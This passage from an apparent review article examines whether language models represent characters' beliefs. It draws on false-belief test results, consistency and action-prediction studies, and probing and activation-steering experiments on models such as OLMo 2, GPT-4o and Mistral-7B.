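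The sentence that doesn't mention the belief is better evidence that OLMo 2 13B tracks what the character saw. OLMo 2 32B shows the same pattern, with shifts of 58 points for actions and 33 for "thinks". OLMo 2 7B doesn't, because it nearly always names the object's real location when the sentence describes an action.

In the wider sample, larger models did better on false-belief passages and worse on true-belief ones. Instruction tuning reduced the difficulty with false beliefs when the last sentence described an action. Further training for reasoning increased that difficulty and lowered accuracy on true beliefs. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored next-word probabilities directly, so the reasoning models couldn't write out the steps they normally use.

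### Why people also take "thinks" as a hint

A model might reasonably treat "thinks" as a sign of error. A speaker who knows that the keys are in the study, and that Ed knows it too, would naturally say "Ed knows the keys are in the study". Choosing "thinks" suggests that the speaker is unsure or believes Ed is wrong. Some linguists hold that "Ed thinks so" weakly implies that it isn't so. A reader who fully understands belief could still pick up this hint.

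The human answers support this explanation. Trott and colleagues found that, with the other features of the passage held fixed, the word "thinks" multiplied people's odds of naming the first location by about 2.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 73 percent. Roughly half of the 41 models showed a stronger effect and half a weaker one, but what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models.

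The effect of "thinks" alone doesn't show that a model lacks a representation of belief. Children, too, may score poorly on true-belief items because the question puzzles them. But the hint from "thinks" is weak, and the passage gives much stronger evidence when it says that Sean watched Anna move the book. A reader who has worked out what Sean believes should usually rely on that evidence. OLMo 2 13B follows the verb instead on 39 of 48 passages.

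Trott and colleagues suggest that the verb's effect is easier to learn from text than the effect of what a character saw. To learn the second effect, a learner has to piece together the situation from several sentences and keep track of each person in it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues likewise think that learned associations interfere with the models' reasoning about the story, but they don't conclude that the models lack such reasoning. They want the test repeated with other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume".

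### Asking about the person who moved the object

Relying on the hint from "thinks" is hardest to justify when the question is about someone who can't be wrong. Rivière and colleagues changed the last sentence of each passage to ask about the character who had moved the object. In one story, Marta moves some wine from the garage to the fridge, so she knows it is there, whatever David saw.

OLMo 2 13B wrongly favoured the garage after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Davinci-003 made the same kind of mistake about Mark, who had moved the cat in Ullman's altered story. OLMo 2 13B also leaned more towards the garage when David had missed the move, although the question wasn't about David. The verb shifted the odds by a factor of about 9 (3.19 in base-2 log-odds), and David's ignorance shifted them by a factor of about 2.5 (1.35 in base-2 log-odds).

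The influence of David's ignorance is the more serious problem, because a belief representation has to be tied to a particular person. The model seems to have encoded that someone in the story was mistaken without reliably encoding who. But Rivière and colleagues didn't ask people these questions, so we don't know how many readers would take the same hint from "Marta thinks".

They also asked OLMo 2 13B about the facts of each story. It was good at saying where the object was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it. But it did badly when asked who had put the object in its first location, and tended to name the person who had moved it later. Rewording the questions so that they differed as little as possible gave the same result.

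This is surprising because both a belief representation and a rule about where people last saw or put things need to connect the right person to the first location. A model that often gets this connection wrong may reach some of its correct false-belief answers another way. Or it might have the information but fail to use it in an unusual sentence such as "The person who put the shovel in the toolbox was". Answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

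### Steering with a "think" vector

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tried to change the effect of the verb by altering a model's internal activations. They compared the activations of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B at the last word of matching passages, one ending in "Ed thinks the keys are in the" and the other in "Ed goes to get the keys from the". They subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the difference between the two wordings, and called it a "think" vector.

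They then steered the model by adding the vector to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model processed a passage. They built the vector for each story from the other eleven so that information about a story couldn't leak into its own test. Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12.

| Passage | Accuracy after adding the vector | Accuracy after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, action | Higher | Lower |
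| Missed the move, "thinks" | Lower | Lower |
| Saw the move, action | Lower | Higher |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | Little change | Higher |

Most of these changes fit the idea that the vector carries the effect of "thinks". Adding it to a passage that ends with an action makes the model behave more as if it had read "thinks", which raises accuracy when the character is mistaken and lowers it otherwise. The main exception is that adding it to false-belief passages with "thinks" lowered accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the addition is redundant there and may disrupt the model, which already does very well on those passages.

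The researchers changed the activations and left the text alone, so the experiment shows that the difference between the two wordings helps cause the model's choice, rather than only correlating with it. But it doesn't show that the vector represents anyone's belief. A vector that simply pushed the model towards the first location would have much the same effects, raising accuracy when that location is right and lowering it when it is wrong.

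The vector also isn't specific to the verb, because the two sentences differ in other ways that can contribute to it. One ends in "in the" and the other in "from the", and one describes a state and the other an action. In their abstract, Kouwenhoven and colleagues call the vector the causal driver of the models' behaviour on the test. That claim is too strong for an experiment on one model with one pair of sentence types.

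A useful further test, left for later work, is to ask the steered model where the object really is. If that answer also changed, the vector would be affecting the model's answers about locations in general. Steering with information about what a particular character believes would test belief representation more directly.

### When the ability appears in training

The developer of OLMo 2 has published copies of the models saved at many points during training, so researchers can test when an ability appears. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B scored above 80 percent on a broad test of grammar within its first 25 billion tokens. The model took at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on the belief passages, and its scores there kept fluctuating. This order fits the view that a learner needs grammar before it can reason about beliefs in a text, but learning grammar wasn't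 enough.

Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older model family trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Pythia models of every size up to 12 billion parameters stayed at chance. So did OLMo 2 1B, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, late in the main stage of training. A model thus seemed to need both enough parameters and enough training text to improve.

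This may explain why Trott and colleagues found no reliable benefit from training text alone, since more text can't help a model too small to use it. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, though, because the developers of the two families also chose different text.

Models generally learned the basic facts before they succeeded with beliefs. During training, for example, OLMo 2 13B became good at saying where the object was and who had moved it before it improved on the belief passages. This order is equally consistent with the model attributing beliefs and with it following a rule about what people last saw.

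Near the end of its main training, OLMo 2 13B suddenly improved on false-belief passages that ended with an action and, at the same time, suddenly got worse on true-belief passages with "thinks". Both changes would occur if the model had started to favour the first location more, regardless of what the character saw. Someone who followed only the false-belief scores would mistake part of the improvement for growing understanding. A preference for the first location can't be the whole explanation, because the model was still right on 89.6 percent of true-belief passages that ended with an action when this stage finished.

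Training after the main stage again improved OLMo 2 13B's scores on false-belief passages that ended with an action, but hardly changed its scores on passages with "thinks". So the model still did badly on "thinks" passages in which the character had seen the move.

### A speaker's own false beliefs

In all these passages, the model has to work out what someone believes. A different kind of test states the belief outright and checks whether the model can acknowledge it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) uses questions in which a speaker states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that whales are fish. Do I believe that whales are fish?" The right answer is yes, although whales aren't fish.

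*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the published version of the study, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o was right 98.2 percent of the time when the speaker's belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. The most recent models were over 90 percent reliable at judging whether statements were true, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, so a lack of factual knowledge doesn't explain these errors.

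In the stories, the verb "thinks" led models to treat people as mistaken when they weren't. Here the models made the opposite error, failing to attribute a mistaken belief to a speaker who had just stated it. They could have answered correctly by repeating the speaker's words, as could the three-year-olds who were asked about Ellie's cup.

The models may instead have erred because they misjudged what the user was asking. Developers train chatbots to give users accurate information, so a model may treat "Do I believe that whales are fish?" as a request to check the claim, and answer "no" to correct it. A model that does this may still represent the user's belief.

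Results on questions about other people's beliefs give some support to this explanation. The online leaderboard for *Belief in the Machine*, which shows results from the earlier version of the study, lists 80.7 percent accuracy on third-person questions and 54.4 percent on first-person ones. A model without any concept of belief should have trouble with both. The difference suggests that something about addressing the speaker, such as a tendency to correct users, accounts for part of the problem. Researchers could test this by making the question unambiguous, for example by telling the model to report what the speaker believes and not to comment on whether it is true.

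The leaderboard also lists a weakness that a tendency to correct users doesn't obviously explain. The models lacked a robust understanding that knowledge requires truth, which means, for example, that nobody can know that whales are fish. But a model might track Sally's view of the marble well enough without understanding this. The published scores cover models available by 2025 and don't measure those released since. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are no longer among the strongest models.

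## Tests of whether attributed beliefs predict action

A model that represents Sally's belief should use that one representation to say what she thinks, predict where she will look and, if she walks straight to the basket, infer what she must have missed. Its answers should therefore be consistent with each other, while answers produced by separate verbal habits may not be.

Two unrelated habits can agree because both are usually right. If each is right 90 percent of the time, their answers will fit the same belief on 82 percent of two-answer items ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Agreement is evidence of a shared state only if it exceeds this figure, or if the model's errors on different questions occur in the same stories.

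### From seeing to believing to acting

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built a test called BigToM around the chain from what people see to what they believe and do. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The test asks for three kinds of inference:

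- **From seeing to belief.** The story says whether Noor saw the swap, and the model says which milk she thinks is in the pitcher.
- **From seeing to action.** The model predicts what she will do next, which depends on a belief that the story doesn't mention.
- **From action to belief.** The story says what the character does but not what she saw. For example, an octopus opens an oyster and reveals that it has no pearl. A pearl diver named Mei then dives down to collect the oyster, so she presumably still thinks there is a pearl in it.

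Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 write the parts of 200 stories and combined them into 25 versions of each story. The table shows how the March 2023 version of GPT-4 did when the prompt included no worked example and the story didn't state the character's original belief.

| Inference | Character knows of the change | Character doesn't know | Both versions right | Same answer to both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
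| Seeing to belief | 99% | 98% | 97% | 3% |
| Seeing to action | 98% | 81% | 79% | 21% |
| Action to belief | 86% | 53% | 40% | 59% |

The last column follows from the other three. The two versions of a story have opposite right answers, so a model that gets exactly one of them right has given the same answer to both. GPT-4 did this in 59 percent of the stories, which means the character's action made no difference to what it said she believed. When the story also stated her original belief, the first two scores in the bottom row changed to 62 and 77 percent, but GPT-4 still got both versions right in only 40 percent of stories. The extra sentence moved its default answer towards the stated belief but didn't make it better at inferring the character's belief from her action.

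GPT-4 attributed the right beliefs in both versions of 97 percent of the stories but predicted both actions correctly in only 79 percent. So in at least 18 percent of the stories, it got the beliefs right but at least one action wrong. One worked example raised the action score from 79 to 98 percent, even though the example was about a belief and not an action. This suggests that GPT-4 already had most of what it needed to predict the actions. The same example helped less with inferring beliefs from actions, where the score rose from 40 to 53 percent.

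People also find that inference hard. They were right 82 percent of the time when the character knew of the change and 72 percent when she didn't, probably because a reader can't be sure what she noticed. Most of the other models did far worse than chance.

A model might have an advantage on a test it wrote, so Gandhi and colleagues also had Claude 2 write a set of stories. GPT-4 scored about as well on these as on its own stories, and better than Claude 2 did. All these figures are for models from 2023. Evidence about newer models comes from a test that focuses on the step from belief to action.

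### Mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories. In one, the crisps in a can of Pringles are mouldy, and Mary takes the can to a supermarket checkout. The model then answers whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can.

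The set contains 1,147 stories from ten kinds of everyday situation, including second-hand sales, locked phones and restaurant kitchens. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three trained annotators all judged valid. Every question has two possible answers, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
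|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

Stronger models had the same difficulty. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 all scored above 95 percent on the question about awareness, but did at least 30 percent worse at predicting behaviour. Of the 21 models, only o1-preview predicted more than 80 percent of the actions correctly (84.1 percent). It reasons before it answers, which Gu and colleagues compare to prompting an ordinary model to work step by step. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also reason first but scored lower than o1-preview, so such reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap. The study includes no model from 2026.

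Many of the scores are well below the 50 percent that guessing would produce, because the models regularly predicted that Mary would act on a fact she had no way of knowing. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when they predict that Maxi will look for his chocolate in the drawer where it really is.

The high scores on awareness are harder to interpret, because SimpleToM has no true-belief control. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100 percent on it. That model would show a large gap between the first two questions despite having no representation of Mary's mind to use. A second set of stories, in which Mary notices the mould, would test whether a model always denies awareness.

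Even a sound answer to the first question only attributes ignorance to Mary, and the model can give it without representing her as believing that the crisps are fine. The third question is ambiguous because buying the mouldy crisps is reasonable given what Mary knows but a bad idea given the facts. A model that answers "no" may be judging the purchase by the facts.

### One causal model in two settings

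Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, test more directly whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. A person or system with such a model can use it to predict an action from beliefs and desires, or to infer beliefs and desires from an action. This causal model doesn't have to resemble ours. A system that predicted people would choose the fruit they dislike would be wrong about people, but it would be consistent if it also inferred that someone who takes an apple dislikes apples.

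In the first setting, ContainerWorld, a man stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the real contents, what he believes about them and which fruits he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. Nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of desires make 243 cases.

Muchovej and colleagues compared the answers with a rule for a rational agent, who walks to the basket only if he thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket does. GPT-4o agreed with the rule in 87 percent of cases. That alone is weak evidence, because always answering "box" would agree with it in 85 percent. But GPT-4o answered "box" in only 74 percent of cases. These figures imply that it chose the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where the rule requires it, and in 29 where it doesn't. It was therefore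 combining what the man believed with what he wanted, as belief attribution requires.

The second setting, MovieWorld, has the same logical structure as ContainerWorld, and each of its 243 cases corresponds to one there. Alex is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. He has beliefs about which is an action film and which a romance, and he may dislike one of these genres. The inconvenience is waiting rather than walking. GPT-4o agreed with the rule in only 60 percent of cases. Its predictions in the two settings had a correlation of 0.48. If it used one general model of behaviour, the correlation should be close to 1.

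The pattern of errors suggests a less serious problem than a failure to use beliefs. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o chose the later film in all 36 cases where the rule requires it, and also in 97 of the other 207. It may not have treated a long wait as a drawback. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a shorter early version of the study, reproduces them. One asks which container John *would* take fruit from, while the other asks which screening Alex *should* go to. "Should" can sound like a request for advice, which would depend on what is really showing.

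When GPT-4o inferred mental states from actions, its inferences about beliefs were the most consistent between the two settings. The correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when the model had to infer both at once.

### Running the model backwards

The test of consistency uses Bayes' rule. With the man's desires and the real contents held fixed:

$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{belief}) \times P(\text{belief})$$

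In an invented example, John likes only apples. A language model puts the probability that he walks to the basket at 90 percent if he thinks the box contains only oranges, and 10 percent if he thinks it contains apples. If the two beliefs are equally likely at first and John walks to the basket, the probability that he thinks the box contains only oranges is $0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1)$, or 90 percent. A consistent model should give roughly the same figure when asked directly what John believes.

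GPT-4o's direct answers in ContainerWorld didn't correlate positively with the answers that its own predictions implied. In MovieWorld the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs.

A model might be consistent without following Bayes' rule, so Muchovej and colleagues added an easier test. They took the mental state that GPT-4o inferred from an action, gave it back to GPT-4o and checked whether the model predicted that action.

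| What GPT-4o inferred | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | 58% | 83% |
| Both at once | 56% | 89% |

Each situation appears once with each of the two possible actions, so an inference that ignored the action would lead back to the correct action exactly half the time. Two of the ContainerWorld figures are close to half, but the other four are far above it. The bottom row covers only 18 cases per setting, of which 10 were correct in one setting and 16 in the other.

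Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, and that it lacks a theory of mind. The first conclusion is too strong for these results, and the early version of the study calls the agreement in MovieWorld "striking". The evidence does show that GPT-4o fell well short of applying one causal model to both prediction and inference in both settings.

Engineers can make a system consistent by design. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system in which a language model suggests possible mental states and estimates how likely an action is under each, and a separate program applies Bayes' rule. The consistency of such a system is evidence about the program, not the language model.

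### Predicting an opponent and playing against one

A system can also fail to act on its own predictions. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind. Testing only for prediction does little harm with people, since we can usually assume that someone who predicts another person's move will take it into account.

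Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The measure of adaptation is regret, the difference between the points that the best possible player would earn, $r_t^{*}$, and the points the model earns, $r_t$, added up over all $T$ rounds:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

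The best player wins every round, and a player who chooses at random averages zero, so random play has a regret of 1 point per round. The table also shows the regret each player would have if it always made the best reply to the move it predicted.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
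| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In rock, paper, scissors, Llama 2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but played about as well as if it were choosing at random. Riemer and colleagues point out that playing the three moves equally often at random is the game's equilibrium strategy, which protects a player against any opponent but doesn't exploit a predictable one. A model could have learned this strategy from text about the game. Instruction tuning made the Llama 2 models worse at predicting and better at playing, so the two abilities didn't develop together.

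These models date from 2023, and Riemer and colleagues report that Llama 3 does better. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still treats this "knowing-doing gap" as a deeper problem for theory-of-mind tests than models' reliance on leaked test items or shortcuts.

The experiment is only indirectly relevant to the question of belief, however. An opponent that always plays "rock" doesn't need to believe anything, and the best player in the table is a program that doesn't represent anyone's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care about the ability, not how a system achieves it. A better test of belief would use an opponent who acts on mistaken information, so that a player could win only by working out what the opponent thought.

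### A comparison with explicit beliefs

Asking a question is also an action from which we can infer beliefs. If Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", we tend to assume Paul thinks Julian does. We are less likely to assume this if he asks whether John *thinks* so. Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, told three GPT models either that Julian is Cuban or that he is German, then asked how certain Paul was. They used earlier ratings from people who answered the same questions.

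Pan and Bergen compared the GPT models with a Bayesian model from the Rational Speech Acts framework. The Bayesian model contains an explicit quantity for what the speaker believes. It calculates how likely a speaker with each degree of belief would be to choose these words over the alternatives, and combines the result with the claim's initial plausibility. The comparison covered only "know" and "think", the two verbs the Bayesian model was designed for. The scores below use the usual form of Akaike's criterion, in which lower is better.

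| Predictions from | Score against people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 221.6 |
| GPT-4 | 309.3 |
| GPT-4o | 342.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 380.4 |

Adding the Bayesian model's predictions to any GPT model's improved the fit, but adding a GPT model's predictions to the Bayesian model's did not. However, GPT-4 came closest to people's ratings for "know". Pan and Bergen suggest that explicit representations of belief may be necessary for humanlike inferences.

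The comparison favours the Bayesian model in one respect, because its creators had fitted its parameters to people's ratings from related experiments. The GPT models were not fitted this way, and had to express their judgements as a number between 0 and 1. Asking a different question also changed GPT-4's pattern of answers. More importantly, Pan and Bergen assume that the GPT models lack explicit belief representations because nobody built any in, but a model could have learned one during training and used it less well than a program designed for the purpose. The result is good evidence that reasoning about beliefs helps explain what people do with such sentences, but much weaker evidence about what the GPT models represent.

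### How much an inconsistency proves

Humans don't always apply what they know about beliefs either. In Rhodes and Brandone's study, three-year-olds opened the right door for a mistaken adult but gave the wrong answer when asked what she thought, so they probably had some grasp of her mistake that their answers didn't show. Muchovej and colleagues expected near-perfect correlations from GPT-4o, but they compared it with rules rather than with people who had read the same prompts, so their study doesn't show how close to perfect a person would come. The comparison with humans is a weaker defense of the models on SimpleToM, because Gu and colleagues found that people were more consistent across the three questions than the models were.

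The evidence also comes from few models. Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and their method works only on models whose developers reveal token probabilities. They expect other models to perform similarly, because language models struggle to recover causal structure from statistical patterns. Later models could refute that prediction, and the jump in SimpleToM scores from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview shows how much results can change.

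Another reply is that a model can represent a belief but fail to use it. In support of this, GPT-4 predicted actions much better after one example about belief. A state could count as a representation of Noor's belief even if it helped the model with only some predictions of what she does, but not if it never helped. The model's problem would then be connecting that state to the question. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that researchers could read characters' beliefs from the activations of language models, but that this alone didn't show whether the models used that information in their social reasoning. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the predicted action changes too.

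## Probing and steering belief information inside models

Researchers test whether a model's activations contain information about a character's belief by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the belief from the activations. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain that information in a form that is simple to extract. Researchers can then steer the model by shifting its activations in the direction the probe found, and see whether its answers change.

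### How a probe works

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), the starting point for this work, uses the BigToM stories by Gandhi and colleagues. In one story, a coworker swaps the oat milk in Noor's pitcher for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what is in the pitcher. Each statement has one label for whether Noor believes it and another for whether it is true in the story.

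| Version of the story | Statement | True for Noor | True in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no |

They gave these texts to Mistral-7B, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters, and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and every layer has several. For each head, Zhu and colleagues trained one probe per label. The probe multiplies each number $x_i$ in the head's output by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and turns the sum into the probability that the label is "yes":

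$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for statements labelled "yes" and low for the others. In an invented example, a head outputs only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and $b$ is −0.5. The sum is 1, so $p$ is about 0.73, and the probe classifies the statement as true for Noor. The weights also define a direction, and adding a positive multiple of them to the head's output raises $p$.

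### Decoding and steering in Mistral-7B

Probes could identify what was true in the story from many of the attention heads, with accuracy as high as 97.8 percent. For what the character believed, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 percent accurate. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 different splits of the stories into training and validation sets, the best head averaged 78.3 percent.

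They then chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output by a fixed amount while the model answered questions about what characters believed. They used the directions from the two probes and a direction from a third probe, which predicts both labels at once and so distinguishes all four rows of the table above. This third direction points towards the last row, where the statement is true for the character but false in the story.

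| Direction of steering | True-belief items | False-belief items | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in the story" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character, false in the story" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The last direction doubled accuracy on false-belief items. A random direction did almost nothing, so merely disturbing these heads doesn't explain the improvement. Accuracy on true-belief items fell by 10 points, partly because the steered model more often failed to answer in the required form. The model still got both versions of a story right far more often than before. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised false-belief accuracy from 47 to 74 percent and lowered true-belief accuracy from 73 to 63 percent. The share of stories with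 both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 percent.

Steering towards "true for the character" changed very little and had no useful effect, even though a probe can read the character's belief from that direction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger information about the story's facts overwhelms it.

The most effective direction, taken from the belief questions, also worked on other kinds of questions. When the researchers applied it to questions about action, false-belief accuracy rose from 30 to 40 percent. On the ToMi stories, it rose from 64 to 71 percent. Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 57 and 58 percent, so the steering hadn't made the model better at everything.

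Some of the improvement may have come from changes in how the model answered rather than in what it represented. In at least three of the 33 false-belief answers that steering corrected, the unsteered model had picked the wrong one of two lettered options but written the right belief beside it. For example, it chose the option for crushed tomatoes, then wrote that the chef Juan believes his tomatoes are ripe and perfect but they are actually crushed.

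The researchers also used the same directions for every story, so the steering contained no information about milk or tomatoes. It could make Mistral-7B answer from a character's point of view more often, but it couldn't replace one belief with another. Like the "think" vector that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used, it may work partly by pushing the model towards one kind of answer, in this case whatever conflicts with the facts.

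### More models and different prompts

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used the same stories but read each layer's overall activations instead of the output of individual heads. For the largest model, this gave the probe up to 16,385 adjustable numbers, so many that it might learn the answers itself from accidental patterns in the data.

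They used two controls to check for this. In the first, they retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, and the probes did no better than chance. In the second, they compressed the activations to a few dimensions that capture most of the variation, which leaves the probes far fewer numbers to adjust. The probes generally kept most of their accuracy.

Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the probes capture structured belief representations and not spurious correlations. The controls support a weaker conclusion, that the probes' success doesn't come from memorising labels or from their size alone. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to every property of the stories, including whether the character saw the change, so it can't show which of these properties the original probe used.

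Probes for the character's belief were more accurate in larger models, reaching about 80 percent in Llama 2 13B and 60 percent in Pythia 12B. Llama 2's training text was nearly seven times as large as Pythia's, which may explain the difference. Fine-tuning helped the smaller models most. It raised accuracy by up to 29 points in Llama 2 7B and 26 points in Pythia 6.9B, but by very little in Llama 2 70B. The fine-tuned Pythia model was trained on instructions and responses but not on human ratings, so instruction training alone can produce a large gain.

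The decoded beliefs were also fragile. Accuracy generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement, added an irrelevant statement from another story, or specified that the statement was about the end of the story. Specifying the end should have helped, because Noor may be right about the milk at the start and wrong at the end. Accuracy rose only when the story spelled out the character's initial belief. Probes for what was true in the story stayed at about 95 percent accuracy or higher under all these changes.

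This fragility makes it harder to treat the probe's output as a stable record of Noor's belief, since ten meaningless tokens don't change what she thinks. But the tokens could also interfere with how the model processes the statement, or move the information where the probe can't detect it. Testing the model's answers on the same altered prompts would help distinguish these possibilities, since the fault is probably in the probe if the answers stay correct when it fails.

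Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models with a different method, adding a vector to their activations as they answered. The vector was the average difference between a model's activations for a story followed by a desired answer and for the same story followed by an undesired one. In the chat version of Llama 2 13B, this raised accuracy on belief questions from 84 to 97 percent when the character's belief was true and from 56 to 94 percent when it was false. The vector came from belief questions but also improved answers about action.

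They describe the vector as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But taking Noor's perspective changes the answer only when her belief is false, so it's odd that the vector also helped with true beliefs. It even helped in control stories where the event changed nothing, such as one where a musician starts playing while Noor makes the latte. A vector that partly separates right answers from wrong ones would explain all three improvements. One test would be to build a vector from right and wrong answers to questions unrelated to minds, and see whether it helps as much with false beliefs.

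### Models that process video

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended the method to models that accept video as well as text. They generated 1,296 short videos of two agents moving between three rooms on a grid, where a closed door blocks an agent's view. They paired each video with a written description of events and probed the attention heads of two models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL.

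In LLaVA-Next-Video, many attention heads from the middle layers to the last distinguished correct from incorrect descriptions of the character's perspective and belief. The spread was wider than Zhu and colleagues found in Mistral-7B, perhaps because the grid world is simple. Li and colleagues also report that steering the heads improved the models' performance.

The extension shows that the method can be used on models that process video as well as text, but it doesn't show that these models infer beliefs from the videos. The probed inputs also included written descriptions, so the information could have come from the text. In addition, an example can be labelled incorrect either because it presents events from the wrong perspective or because it draws the wrong conclusion about a belief. A probe that detects only mismatched perspectives could therefore classify some items correctly without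 using any information about beliefs.

### Damaging a few parameters

Damaging part of a model is another way to test whether the model uses that part. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated which parameters most affected a model's answers on theory-of-mind stories. They excluded the ones that also mattered for ordinary text and replaced those that remained with the average value of the surrounding parameters. Changing these parameters, roughly 0.001 percent of the model's total, lowered its average score, while changing the same number at random had virtually no effect.

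Wu and colleagues tested the models on Kosinski's stories, which include true-belief controls. If the damage were specific to false belief, it should mainly affect stories in which the character is mistaken. The table compares two kinds of unexpected-contents story before and after the change. In the control, someone tells the character what is really in the container.

| Model | Character is mistaken | Someone tells the character the truth |
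|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66% → 32% | 94.5% → 81.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 87.5% → 96% | 89.5% → 66.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 50% → 52.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 18.5% → 54.5% | 77% → 40% |

Only the first model fits that prediction. The other three did better on the false-belief stories and much worse on the control, as they would if they had come to rely more on the label and less on what people told the character. Someone who tested only the false-belief stories could conclude that the damage had improved Qwen 2.5's theory of mind.

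The damage also affected tasks that don't involve beliefs. Most of the models became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and scored lower on MMLU. Llama 3 8B also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose by about a fifth, although Wu and colleagues say that the models' ability to predict such text hardly changed.

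Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these models encode the positions of words. The parameters they changed help attention heads use those positions to find the right earlier token. A model that can't do this will have trouble connecting Noor with what she saw, and also trouble copying a sentence. The researchers link the loss to general language understanding. Jamba, a model that encodes positions differently, also answered questions about many of the stories correctly, but none of the changes the researchers tried lowered its average score.

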